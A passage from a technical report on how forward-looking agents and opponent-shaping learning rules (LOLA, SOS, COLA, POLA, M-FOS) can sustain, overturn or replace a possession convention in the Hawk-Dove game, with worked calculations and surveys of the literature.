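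More harmful fights make it easier to assemble a large enough bloc, because a smaller share of the population is needed, but only very patient players would want to join. With C = 10, a bloc of 24% works as quickly as a bloc of 60% does in the standard game. However, its members lose 4 instead of 1 each time they fight an outside owner, so a campaign of 100 such fights is worthwhile only if their discount factor is above about 0.996, compared with 0.989 in the standard game.

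Even patient members of a large bloc have a reason to shirk. One member's fights barely change what owners learn, so a member that yields avoids injury and still benefits from the campaign. Foresight alone does not keep members fighting, so the bloc needs some other way to do it.

### Rare mistakes and clever agents

Conventions can also change without anybody intending it. Young (1993) and Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied populations of myopic players who occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes close together can tip such a population from one convention to another. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become vanishingly rare. *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008) summarises these results as showing that, in two-action coordination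 games, the population spends most of its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

In a game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the equilibrium with the larger product of what each player would lose by deviating alone. Under the possession convention in the standard game, an owner who yields loses 1 and an intruder who fights loses 1, so the product is 1. The reverse convention also gives 1, so the two tie. If owners and intruders differ in how much they value the prize or suffer from injury, the possession convention is risk-dominant exactly when V/C is higher for owners.

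A small difference between what the prize is worth to owners and to intruders is enough to favor the possession convention. If C stays at 4 and the prize is worth 2.2 to owners and 1.8 to intruders, upsetting the possession convention takes mistakes by 55% of the players in one role, while upsetting the reverse convention takes mistakes by 45%. If players respond to samples of 20 past contests, the difference is two mistakes. When each mistake has a probability of 1%, the population is roughly 10,000 times less likely to leave the possession convention than to leave its reverse. But both events are extremely rare, which is why many economists have doubted that such long-run predictions matter in practice.

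Adding a little foresight to these models can leave the long-run outcome unchanged. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Saez-Marti and Weibull, 1998) adds "clever" agents to Young's model. These agents assume that others will reply myopically to past play, and choose the best reply to that. They sometimes do better than myopic agents, but if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the population still settles in the long run on the Nash bargaining solution, as it does without them.

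Matros (2000), in *Clever agents in adaptive learning*, extended the analysis to all finite two-player games. The long-run prediction is a minimal curb set, a smallest set of actions that contains every best reply to beliefs about the actions in it. Matros proved that clever agents do not change which set is selected as long as they make up less than the whole population, although they may change how often each action in it occurs. The result applies directly to possession, because each convention in the game between owner and intruder is a minimal curb set. Each convention has only one action per role, so clever agents cannot change how often actions occur within it. The result does not automatically extend to deeper reasoning. Khan and Peeters (2012), in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play*, allowed several levels of reasoning and found that play without mistakes still reaches a minimal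 curb set, but that rare mistakes may select a different one.

Clever agents would also be harder for a bloc to teach. A clever owner looks at how owners have behaved, works out that intruders' best reply is to yield, and therefore fights. It ignores the record of intruders, so a bloc of aggressive intruders can change its behavior only indirectly, by making enough myopic owners yield to change the record of owners. Until then, the clever owner loses 1 every time it meets a member of the bloc.

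These agents predict one step of other people's learning but ignore how their own actions affect it. This does them little harm in a large anonymous population.

### Patient players with a common interest

*Evolutionary Equilibrium with Forward-Looking Players* (Blume, 1995) models N players who meet at random, revise their strategies at random moments and occasionally make mistakes. Each player has full foresight, meaning it correctly predicts how the population's strategies will change, and maximises its discounted payoff. One player's choice affects the others' later choices, but the effect becomes negligible as N grows.

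One of Blume's results holds for every symmetric game, including the possession game with its four strategies. If encounters are brief and players can revise their strategies only rarely, even patient players act myopically, because other people change so slowly that the present population is a good enough guide. Foresight can therefore matter only if people can change their behaviour fairly often.

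Blume's best-known result applies only to two-action coordination games with patient players who can revise their choices often enough. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Everyone is better off if all hunt stag, but hare is risk-dominant, because stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the others choose it. Blume proved that if players are patient enough and mistakes rare enough, the population moves to hare from every starting point, although one might expect patient players to reach stag.

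The proof considers only strategies of the form "hunt stag if enough others do". If everyone hunts hare and expects a general switch to stag, a very patient player would find that, on average over the switch, about half of the others hunted stag. Stag needs three quarters of the others to hunt it, so the player would stay with hare and the switch would not begin. There also cannot be a tipping point between the two outcomes. A patient player at that point could decide which way the population went and would always choose stag, so the population would tip earlier than the supposed tipping point.

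The second step relies on all players preferring the same outcome, but in a Hawk-Dove contest they do not. A player who is usually the owner would tip the population towards the possession convention, and one who is usually the intruder would tip it towards the reverse. If all players took both roles equally often and could choose only between these two conventions, the standard game would become a coordination game, but both conventions would give a payoff of 1 and neither would be risk-dominant. Blume's theorem does not cover that tie, but it shows that patience alone does not enable a population to choose the better convention, even when everyone agrees which one is better.

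### When shared expectations are enough

A result that does cover contests between owners and intruders comes from *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Matsui and Matsuyama, 1991). Matsui and Matsuyama asked whether expectations alone could move a population from one equilibrium to another. Each player in their model is a negligible part of the population, so nobody can manipulate anybody else. In the version that Oyama and colleagues set out, each role has its own population. Players commit to an action and can change it only at random moments, on average once per unit of time. At those moments, they choose the action with the highest discounted payoff, given how they expect both populations to move. On a perfect-foresight path, these expectations are correct. The friction, θ, is the rate at which players discount the future over the average length of a commitment.

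Suppose that everyone in the standard game follows the possession convention but comes to believe that, from now on, every owner will switch to Dove and every intruder to Hawk at the first opportunity. If that belief were right, a share 1 − e^(−t) of intruders would be fighting by time t. An owner who chooses now gives more weight to the near future, when most intruders would still be yielding. The weighted average share of fighting intruders over the owner's commitment is 1/(2 + θ), which is below one half whenever θ is positive, so the owner keeps fighting. An intruder reasons similarly and keeps yielding, so the expected switch does not happen. No switch could be faster than this one, so no other belief about the future would make them switch either.

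Now let the prize be worth 1.8 to owners and 2.2 to intruders, with C still 4 and θ = 0.1. An owner expects 47.6% of intruders to fight on average, which is above its new threshold of 45%, so it yields. An intruder expects 52.4% of owners to fight, which is below its threshold of 55%, so it fights. The belief comes true, and the population moves from possession to the reverse convention even though no player tried to teach another.

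Matsui and Matsuyama proved the general version. When friction is small enough, a strict equilibrium is the only one that is both absorbing and globally accessible if and only if it is risk-dominant. Absorbing means that expectations cannot lead a population away once it is close, and globally accessible means that some perfect-foresight path leads there from any starting point. For possession, even a small difference in V/C therefore decides which convention has both properties. If owners have the higher V/C, a population with foresight will keep the possession convention and can switch to it from the reverse convention. If intruders have the higher V/C, the population can switch from possession to the reverse. The theorem shows only that such a switch is possible. Staying with the existing convention is also a perfect-foresight path, and the model does not explain how everyone would come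 to expect a change at the same moment.

People might also forecast wrongly or disagree, so Matsui and Oyama (2002), in *Rationalizable Foresight Dynamics*, allowed players to hold different and mistaken expectations, as long as each player expects a path on which others also act on such expectations. One of their theorems applies to the standard possession game, because following the possession convention is the best choice for anyone who expects more than half of the others to follow it. It implies that once everyone follows the convention, no mixture of such forecasts can lead the population away from it at any positive discount rate. The same is true of the reverse convention.

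But foresight makes both conventions more fragile if some players already deviate. Among myopic players, a bloc that follows the reverse rule in both roles would need more than half of the population to bring everyone else over. Among forward-looking players who all expect a general switch, it needs only θ/(2 + 2θ) of the population, which is about 4.5% when θ is 0.1. In the standard game, the bloc's members would gain nothing from the switch unless they were intruders more often than owners.

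Mistaken forecasts do much more damage without a possession cue. Matsui and Oyama also analysed games with the payoffs of Hawk-Dove in which players cannot condition on a role. If everyone forecasts correctly, the population stays at the usual mixture of half Hawk and half Dove. If forecasts can differ and err, the share of Hawks can drift. A newcomer who expects others to move towards Dove chooses Hawk, and the share of Hawks keeps rising if successive newcomers make the same mistake. In the standard game, it can reach about 73% when θ is 1 and 95% when θ is 0.1. At 95%, nine contests in ten are fights, and the average payoff falls to about −0.8, compared with 0.5 in the stable mixture. Less friction allows a wider drift because newcomers give more weight to the future, which they have misjudged, than they would with more friction, and less to the injuries they will suffer now.

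In these models, forward-looking players cannot overturn the possession convention if players are anonymous, meet at random and remember more than a few contests, and if V/C is at least as high for owners as for intruders. A manipulator regains some of the influence it would have in a fixed pair when players recognise one another, interact in small neighbourhoods or act in disciplined blocs. If V/C is higher for intruders, they can overturn the convention without that influence, as long as they expect one another to fight and owners expect it too.

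## Learning rules that anticipate the opponent's next step

A gradient learner calculates each small change in its behaviour as if its opponent's behaviour were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule, LOLA, that drops this assumption. A LOLA learner also changes in small steps, but before each one it predicts a single learning step by its opponent and calculates how its own choice would affect the result of that step. This is far less foresight than the patient intruder had in the fixed-pair theory, where a campaign could run to 21 fights. But LOLA is easy to program, and later work on opponent shaping in machine learning builds on it.

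The rule suits a fixed pair of learners, but Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to random matching by having each learner treat its current opponent as representative of the whole population.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most of them had learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. These results don't necessarily extend to Hawk-Dove, where the same formula pushes both players towards fighting.

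### From one imagined step to three terms

Suppose each player's behaviour depends on one adjustable number, its parameter. The learner's parameter is θ₁ and the opponent's is θ₂, and their expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected payoff after the opponent has taken one naive step, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂. The look-ahead rate η is the step size the learner expects its opponent to use.

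For a small step, a straight-line (first-order Taylor) approximation gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The learner follows the slope of the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. Both factors in the last product depend on θ₁, so the slope has three terms:

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂V₁/∂θ₁ | The gain from changing θ₁ if the opponent stays put |
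| Anticipating | Δθ₂ · ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | How the opponent's expected step alters that gain |
| Shaping | η · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ | The gain from altering the opponent's step |

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipating term to concentrate on shaping, and left the effect of including it to later research. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) put it back. This report calls the version without the term the original form and the version with it the full form. The two forms treat a possession convention differently.

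With either version, the learner must know the opponent's payoffs, its current parameters and how it learns. LOLA is therefore not an uncoupled rule in Schipper's sense, so his proof that uncoupled rules give opponents an incentive to teach the learner does not cover it. When the parameters are hidden, Foerster and colleagues have the learner estimate them from the opponent's past actions, which made cooperation less reliable in their experiments. A learner could also try to steer other internal states of the opponent. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same calculation to any state that the opponent updates in a known way, such as its beliefs, and recovers LOLA as a special case. An owner's tally of past fights would be another such state.

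### LOLA in the standard game

The calculations for Hawk-Dove below are worked illustrations, not published results. Let player 1 play Hawk with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and let the learners adjust these probabilities directly. Roles are fixed, so one player is always the owner and the other always the intruder. In the standard game, player 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = 1 + p − q − 2pq

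and player 2's is 1 + q − p − 2pq. Player 1's naive slope is 1 − 2q, as before. It expects player 2 to change q by η(1 − 2p). The anticipating term is −2η(1 − 2p) and the shaping term is 2η(1 + 2p). Adding them up gives these slopes for player 1:

- full form: 1 − 2q + 8ηp
- original form: 1 − 2q + 2η(1 + 2p)

The shaping term is positive for every value of p and q, because player 2 has less reason to fight when player 1 fights more, and player 1 always does better when player 2 fights less. The term therefore pushes a LOLA learner towards Hawk, whatever its role or its opponent's behaviour.

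In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the shaping term is zero. Defecting gains a player exactly one point whatever the other does, so neither player can change the other's incentive. Shaping works in the repeated version because a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other did in the previous round. A Hawk-Dove learner whose strategy is a single probability of fighting can influence its opponent only by fighting more or less often.

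In a pair that follows the possession convention, the intruder has p = 0 and q = 1. Under the full form, its slope is −1 for any look-ahead rate, so it keeps yielding. The shaping term adds 2η to the slope, which favours Hawk, but the anticipating term cancels this exactly because the intruder also expects the owner to become more aggressive. The original form lacks the anticipating term, so the slope is −1 + 2η and the intruder starts fighting once η exceeds 1/2.

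However, that departure rests on a mistake. The formula assumes that the owner is about to raise its probability of fighting and that a more aggressive intruder could slow the rise. But the owner already fights every time, so that probability can't rise. An intruder that took this limit into account would see no benefit in being more aggressive and would stay with Dove under the original form too.

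If both players always fight, each expects the other to retreat by η. The slope is −1 + 8η in the full form, which is positive when η exceeds 1/8, and −1 + 6η in the original form, which is positive when η exceeds 1/6. Above these rates both players keep fighting, each losing 1 per contest, because each expects its own aggression to make the other back down. Neither backs down, but the learners never revise their expectations because the rule doesn't compare the imagined step with what the opponent did.

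More dangerous fights make this trap easier to fall into. For general V and C, mutual fighting sustains itself under the full form when η exceeds (C − V)/C². With C = 10 instead of 4, the threshold falls from 0.125 to 0.08. A worse injury gives each player a stronger reason to retreat, but it also leads each to expect the other to retreat faster, and above the threshold this expectation outweighs the reason to retreat.

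Which outcome a pair reaches depends on where it starts and who is looking ahead. Take the earlier starting point, where the owner fights 60% of the time and the intruder 40%, and let each learner move by a tenth of its slope. Under the full form, the pairs end up as follows:

| Owner | Intruder | Where they settle | Owner's payoff | Intruder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | Owner fights, intruder yields | 2 | 0 |
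| Naive | LOLA, η = 0.2 | Intruder fights, owner yields | 0 | 2 |
| LOLA, η = 0.2 | LOLA, η = 0.2 | Owner fights, intruder yields | 2 | 0 |
| LOLA, η = 0.3 | LOLA, η = 0.3 | Both always fight | −1 | −1 |

A small change in who looks ahead, or how far, can preserve the convention, reverse it or replace it with permanent fighting. In the second row, the intruder becomes more aggressive from the start. After three steps it fights more than half the time, and the naive owner begins to retreat. In the third row, the owner's lean towards Hawk leads it to fight every time before the intruder has become aggressive enough to hold out. Once the owner always fights, the intruder keeps becoming more aggressive only if its probability of fighting is above 1/(8η), which is 0.625 when η is 0.2 and about 0.42 when η is 0.3.

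The look-ahead rates in the last three rows are two or three times the real learning step, so these LOLA learners overestimate how quickly a naive opponent would change. If η is instead 0.1, matching the real step, both a LOLA intruder facing a naive owner and a pair of LOLA learners settle on the possession convention from this starting point, although they would not do so from every starting point.

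The same calculation applies to players who swap roles, which is closer to a real possession rule. Suppose each player is the owner half the time and keeps a separate probability of fighting for each role. A player's behaviour in each role then affects only half of its contests, which has the same effect as halving η. Mutual fighting sustains itself above 1/4 under the full form and above 1/3 under the original.

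### The same behaviour in different parameters

Programs usually adjust log-odds, which can take any value, and convert them into probabilities with the sigmoid function. This prevents a step from producing a probability above 1, but it also changes what LOLA does.

If player 2 fights with probability q, a small change in its log-odds changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, which is close to zero when q is near 0 or 1. This factor enters the shaping calculation twice, once when player 2 computes its slope and again when its step changes its behaviour. The effective look-ahead rate is therefore η[q(1 − q)]². That is η/16 if player 2 fights half the time, about η/120 at 90%, and about η/10,000 at 99%.

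A shaper therefore has almost no influence over an opponent whose behaviour is nearly certain. If both players fight 90% of the time, each keeps pressing only if η is above about 14, compared with 0.11 when they adjust probabilities directly. At 99%, η must be above about 1,260. An owner firmly committed to fighting is quite safe from a LOLA intruder that uses log-odds, simply because of how the program represents its behaviour.

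The sigmoid can also make fighting last even without foresight. A learner's own slope carries a factor of p(1 − p), so a player that nearly always fights learns very slowly. Two naive learners that fight 99% of the time, each moving its log-odds by a tenth of the slope, take about 1,000 steps to drop to fighting 90% of the time. An experimenter could easily mistake this slow learning for stubbornness, which is another reason to run naive learners in the same game for comparison.

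Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the choice of parameters can change what LOLA learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA normally learns tit-for-tat, they rewrote each player's five parameters as combinations of one another. The same strategies were still possible, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. They also gave two copies of the same neural network different weights that produced identical behaviour, and a single LOLA update made the copies behave very differently. This is especially a problem when a learner has to guess its opponent's parameters from the opponent's actions, because many sets of parameters fit the same actions and LOLA responds differently to each.

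Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits how far behaviour may change instead of how far parameters may change. The learner looks for the new policy with the best payoff after the opponent's response, minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. It assumes that the opponent responds by solving a similar problem with its own penalty. The payoffs and penalties depend only on what the players do, and Zhao and colleagues proved that, as long as each problem has a unique solution, players who behave the same before an update also behave the same after it, however their policies are parameterised. LOLA is an approximation to POLA that uses linear approximations of the payoffs and penalises distance between parameters.

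POLA restores the influence over the opponent that the sigmoid removes, and this can undermine the possession convention. Suppose a pair follows the convention, changes in behaviour are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Zhao and colleagues' practical versions, and both penalties have a weight of 0.25. If the intruder jumps from never fighting to fighting 90% of the time, it expects the owner to respond by reducing its own fighting from 100% to about 31%. The intruder then expects a payoff of about 1.02, or about 0.45 after the penalty, whereas it gets 0 by continuing to yield, so it abandons the convention in one update. If both weights are 0.5, it keeps to the convention.

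But an exact solution usually can't be computed, so practical versions of POLA approximate it with repeated gradient steps. An intruder that starts from the convention and searches this way would not find the jump. Fighting a little more often only lowers its score, because the owner doesn't start to retreat until the intruder fights more than half the time.

### Arrogant behaviour

POLA removes the dependence on parameters, but a more basic problem with LOLA remains. Letcher and colleagues isolated it in a simple example, the Tandem game. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and choose how hard to pedal forwards, x and y. Their losses, which they want to keep low, are

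L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each player prefers to pedal forwards, but pedalling against each other increases both players' losses. Two naive learners settle where their efforts, x and y, add up to 1. At that point, neither can reduce its loss by changing only its own effort, and their losses add up to zero.

LOLA learners don't stay at such a point even if they start there. Each calculates that for every extra unit of its own effort, the other will ease off by 2η units at its next step, which makes it worth pushing harder. Both do this, and neither eases off as expected. For η below 1/4, they settle where

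x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η)

With η = 0.1, the total effort is 1.33 instead of 1, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues found the same average loss across 300 simulated runs and called this behaviour arrogant. When η is above 1/4, the learners never settle, and their total effort grows without limit.

Mutual fighting between LOLA learners in Hawk-Dove has the same cause. Always fighting is not a best reply to an opponent who always fights, so naive learners would move away from mutual fighting. LOLA learners with a high enough look-ahead rate stay there because each learner's update anticipates that the other will give way. Learners in Hawk-Dove can still settle on the possession convention under the full form, whereas in the Tandem game LOLA preserves none of the points where naive learners would settle.

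The riders could do better than even those points. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, point out that with x + y = 0.5 and equal effort, each would have a loss of −0.25. Their learners reach this outcome by giving some weight to each other's losses and adjusting that weight as they learn. This changes what the players are trying to achieve, so the result doesn't show how foresight affects players who care only about their own payoff.

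### LookAhead and SOS

LOLA contains a timing error. A learner chooses its new parameters as if the opponent's simultaneous step could respond to them, but as Letcher and colleagues note, the opponent can't see those parameters until the following step. A learner that corrects this error treats the opponent's next step as already determined by present behaviour and prepares for it. Its formula keeps the anticipating term and drops the shaping term, the reverse of the original LOLA.

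Zhang and Lesser introduced the resulting rule in 2010, before LOLA, and Letcher and colleagues later named it LookAhead. Zhang and Lesser proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games such as Hawk-Dove. Letcher and colleagues extended the theory to every game with smooth losses. A point is a fixed point if each player's naive slope is zero there, and a stable fixed point also passes a test on the second derivatives, similar to the one that identifies a minimum. LookAhead converges to any stable fixed point if it starts close enough, the learning steps are small, and the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at that point.

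In the standard game, a LookAhead player's slope is 1 − 2q − 2η(1 − 2p). At the convention, the intruder's slope is −1 − 2η, so it is pushed toward yielding more strongly than a naive learner. If both players always fight, each has a slope of −1 + 2η, and both retreat unless η is above 1/2. Above 1/2, each expects the other to fight less than half the time after one step, so both keep fighting, although this would be the right reply only if just one of them were about to retreat. LookAhead can therefore also cause permanent fighting, but only with a look-ahead rate four times as high as full LOLA needs.

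LookAhead gives up LOLA's main advantage, since it makes no attempt to influence the opponent and mostly defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which starts from LookAhead and adds back as much shaping as is safe. It multiplies the shaping term by a weight between 0 and 1, which it sets afresh at every step using two tests:

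- If shaping pushes the pair in broadly the same direction as LookAhead, the weight can be 1. If shaping pushes the other way, SOS reduces the weight so that shaping cancels at most a chosen fraction a of LookAhead's movement, with a below 1.
- If the players' naive slopes are small, which suggests that a fixed point is near, the weight can be no larger than the squared length of the vector of slopes. Shaping therefore fades out as the pair approaches the point.

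SOS uses the smaller of the two weights. The direction test ensures that SOS can settle only at a fixed point of the game. The fading weight allows it to converge to stable fixed points when it starts near them. With random starting values, SOS almost surely avoids strict saddles, points from which at least one direction leads away. All three guarantees require small learning steps. In the Tandem game, SOS reached the correct outcome, with an average loss of 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

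In Hawk-Dove, the direction test prevents most of the damage from the shaping term. If both players always fight and η is 0.3, the LookAhead slope is −0.4 and the shaping term is 1.8, so full LOLA has a slope of 1.4 and the players keep fighting. With a = 0.5, SOS cuts the weight on shaping to about 0.11, which gives a slope of −0.2, and both players begin to back down. At the convention, both tests allow a weight of 1, so SOS behaves like full LOLA and leaves the convention in place. But when η is above 1/2, LookAhead itself favours fighting, and the direction test no longer reduces the weight on shaping.

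The only fixed point inside the standard game, where both players fight half the time, is a strict saddle, so SOS will almost surely avoid this role-blind mixture. But the SOS convergence theorem doesn't cover the conventions. When the players learn probabilities directly, the conventions lie at the edge of the allowed range, where each player still has a reason to move further but can't. When they learn log-odds, the conventions lie at infinity. The possession convention's safety under SOS therefore rests on the calculation above.

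### COLA

A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when the opponent is also a LOLA learner. Letcher and colleagues described arrogance as the result of two learners each expecting the other to comply, and this false assumption seemed a natural explanation for the arrogance. If that explanation is right, learners with correct models of each other should not be arrogant.

One way to correct the assumption is to add levels of prediction. A second-order LOLA learner expects a first-order LOLA opponent, a third-order learner expects a second-order one, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that it gained nothing against a first-order one. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) asked in *COLA* what happens if the levels continue forever. If the predictions converge, the two learners normally predict each other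 correctly. But the predictions may not converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, each new level roughly doubles the predicted step.

Willi and colleagues therefore defined consistency directly. Two update rules are consistent if each gives exactly the step that a shaping learner would take when it correctly predicts the other's step. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains a pair of neural networks to meet this condition as closely as possible. They proved that, in a simple zero-sum game, linear consistent rules converge at any look-ahead rate, whereas LOLA and SOS diverge at rates above 1.

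Consistent learning rules can still be arrogant, however. In the Tandem game with η = 1, Willi and colleagues found two different pairs of consistent linear rules. In one pair, each rider changes its effort by −(x + y − 2)/2. Starting from the ordinary fixed point, where x + y = 1, both riders push harder and reach x + y = 2 in a single step, where the average loss is 2 instead of 0. Each rider predicts the other's step perfectly, but both push too hard because each correctly believes that if it had pushed less, the other would have pushed even harder.

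The standard game gives a similar result. If the learners adjust probabilities directly and η is below about 0.35, exactly one pair of linear rules is consistent. This pair keeps the possession convention but also makes mutual fighting self-sustaining once η is above about 0.14. Correct predictions raise that threshold only slightly from LOLA's 0.125.

For a fixed pair that adjusts probabilities directly in the standard game, the calculations give the following thresholds for η:

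| Rule | Both keep fighting if η is above | Intruder abandons the convention if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | Never | Never |
| LookAhead | 1/2 | Never |
| Original LOLA | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full LOLA | 1/8 | Never |
| SOS | 1/2 | Never |
| Consistent linear rules (η below 0.35) | About 0.14 | Never |

### The Chicken result

Willi and colleagues also ran these methods in a version of Chicken without a possession cue. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −100. At high look-ahead rates, SOS and LOLA with the straight-line approximation both crashed. COLA, higher-order LOLA, and a version of LOLA that calculates the imagined step exactly all swerved.

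The crashes under SOS are surprising because the method was designed to prevent arrogance, but a rough calculation suggests a reason. Suppose both drivers start with a 50% chance of driving straight, adjust log-odds and use a rate of 0.5 for both learning and look-ahead. The penalty for a crash is so large that the step each driver imagines the other taking would cut the other's chance of driving straight from 50% to about 0.2%. The straight-line approximation extends the slope at 50% much too far and predicts a probability of about −100%. This impossible value makes driving straight look extremely attractive. A single update then makes a crash almost certain, and the slopes there are so small that the drivers can hardly learn to avoid it.

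SOS doesn't prevent this because LookAhead uses the same approximation and also favours driving straight. Exact LOLA moves only from 50% to about 57% in its first step. This explains how the two versions can diverge, but not why exact LOLA later swerves. Willi and colleagues found a difference between the two versions only in Chicken.

The swerving also doesn't show that shaping is beneficial. Competitive gradient descent (CGD), which finds a local equilibrium between the two players' updates and isn't designed to shape the opponent, swerved too. The consistency of a learner's predictions doesn't seem to decide whether it swerves either. At a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA's predictions were almost perfectly consistent, with an error of about 0.01. The error was about 2,400 for ordinary LOLA and about 47,000 for fourth-order LOLA, yet fourth-order LOLA appeared to swerve reliably.

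The result is also limited as evidence about possession, because two drivers who both swerve are sharing, as two Doves do, rather than following a convention about who gives way. Either driver would gain a point by going straight. With log-odds, both may stay near swerving for a long time only because learning is slow there, so the outcome may not be a true resting point. The experiment still shows that anticipating learners can produce the worst outcome in Chicken without intending to fight forever, and that a numerical shortcut can be enough to cause it.

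### The limits of one step

The rules in this family share a weakness that protects the possession convention. A one-step learner counts the loss from fighting now and the owner's first small retreat, but not the prizes that come after the owner has given up. Suppose a full-form LOLA intruder faces an owner who always fights. Yielding earns the intruder 0. Always fighting would earn it −1 + 3η after the owner's imagined step, which is better than 0 once η is above 1/3. The intruder still doesn't switch, because it considers only small changes, and fighting a little more makes it worse off. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, even an intruder that compared the two extremes directly would expect −0.7 from fighting and would keep yielding. A patient intruder would accept ten fights to make the same owner yield, because it would also count the later prizes.

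According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA's main limitations include its focus on immediate effects, its need to know the opponent's learning rule, and its reliance on higher-order derivatives that are hard to estimate from experience. The paper attributes the same limitations to SOS and COLA.

Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment (2025) replaces the calculation with a simpler adjustment, weighting the opponent's gain from an action by how well the learner has done so far. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this method to larger problems. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) goes further by planning for the opponent's whole course of learning, so a learning program could carry out a long campaign against an owner.

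## Learning rules that plan over many steps of the opponent's learning

Suppose an owner starts out always fighting and, after each contest, changes its probability of fighting by a tenth of the slope of its expected payoff with respect to that probability. If the intruder fights every time, the owner becomes ten percentage points less likely to fight after each contest. The intruder loses 1 in the first contest, then an average of 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Its average payoff turns positive in the fifth contest, but its running total stays negative until the eighth. Ignoring discounting, an intruder that plans seven contests ahead should yield, and one that plans eight ahead should fight. LOLA accounts for only one of the owner's learning steps.

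A programmer could extend LOLA to eight steps by taking derivatives through eight successive updates. But Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) point out in *LOQA* that a computer has to work through such updates one after another and keep track of a large chain of calculations, which is computationally demanding even for a few steps. Later methods avoid these derivatives. Some plan far enough ahead to cover a long campaign, while others plan ahead in a way that leaves it out.

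### M-FOS and the meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treated the opponent's whole course of learning as a second game, the meta-game, which an ordinary learning program can play by trial and error. Each step of the meta-game covers one episode of the underlying game:

1. M-FOS observes the state, which consists of the policies both players used in the last episode.
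2. It makes its move by choosing its own policy for the next episode.
3. The players play the episode. M-FOS's reward is everything it earns in that episode.
4. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and this produces the next state.

In the simple games, 100 such steps make up one run. M-FOS then starts again with a new opponent, and over many runs it adjusts how it chooses policies to raise its total reward per run. A loss in the first episode therefore counts about as much as a gain in the ninetieth. Against the owner described above, an intruder that fights in all 100 contests earns 183.5 in total, while one that respects possession earns 0.

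M-FOS assigns the correct value to the campaign, but training still has to find it. A search that starts from the convention and makes small improvements can get stuck there, as it can with POLA, because fighting slightly more often only adds to the intruder's losses. Lu and colleagues searched with both a genetic algorithm, which tries large random changes, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy gradually. They reported the better result for each pairing. Against LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the genetic algorithm found a strategy that earned −0.73 per round, while LOLA earned −2.09. The strategy PPO found earned −1.03, while LOLA earned −1.02.

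M-FOS does not need to know the opponent's learning rule or payoffs. In the simple games it sees the opponent's exact policy, but in the larger Coin Game it sees only the opponent's behavior. Its need for practice is more demanding. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues object, in the expanded version (apparently from 2026) of their 2019 paper *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, that M-FOS has to train over many opponents' lifetimes in a simulator it can reset. An intruder facing one real owner would have to learn its strategy on simulated owners and hope that the real one learns in the same way.

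The simulated owners would also have to start with policies like those of real owners. Lu and colleagues gave most opponents random initial policies, with about 95% of the starting probabilities between 12% and 88%. Their experiments therefore show M-FOS steering opponents that have no firm habits, which is easier than overturning an established convention.

Two M-FOS players can also learn the meta-game against each other. Neither makes LOLA's mistaken assumption that the other is naive, and they avoid an endless chain of predictions about each other's predictions. But the outcome depends heavily on how they start. Lu and colleagues therefore paired each player with a naive learner with probability λ and with another M-FOS player otherwise. They lowered λ from 1 to 0, slowly enough for each player to stay close to its best strategy against the current mix of opponents. In the Prisoner's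 Dilemma, the two players ended up close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation.

This schedule could be riskier in a contest over possession. Fighting is the best long-run plan against a naive opponent, whether owner or intruder. Two players that learned this in the first phase would therefore start the next by fighting each other. Both would have good reason to avoid 100 episodes of mutual injury, but the schedule does not determine which of them should give way.

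### SHAPER's two kinds of memory

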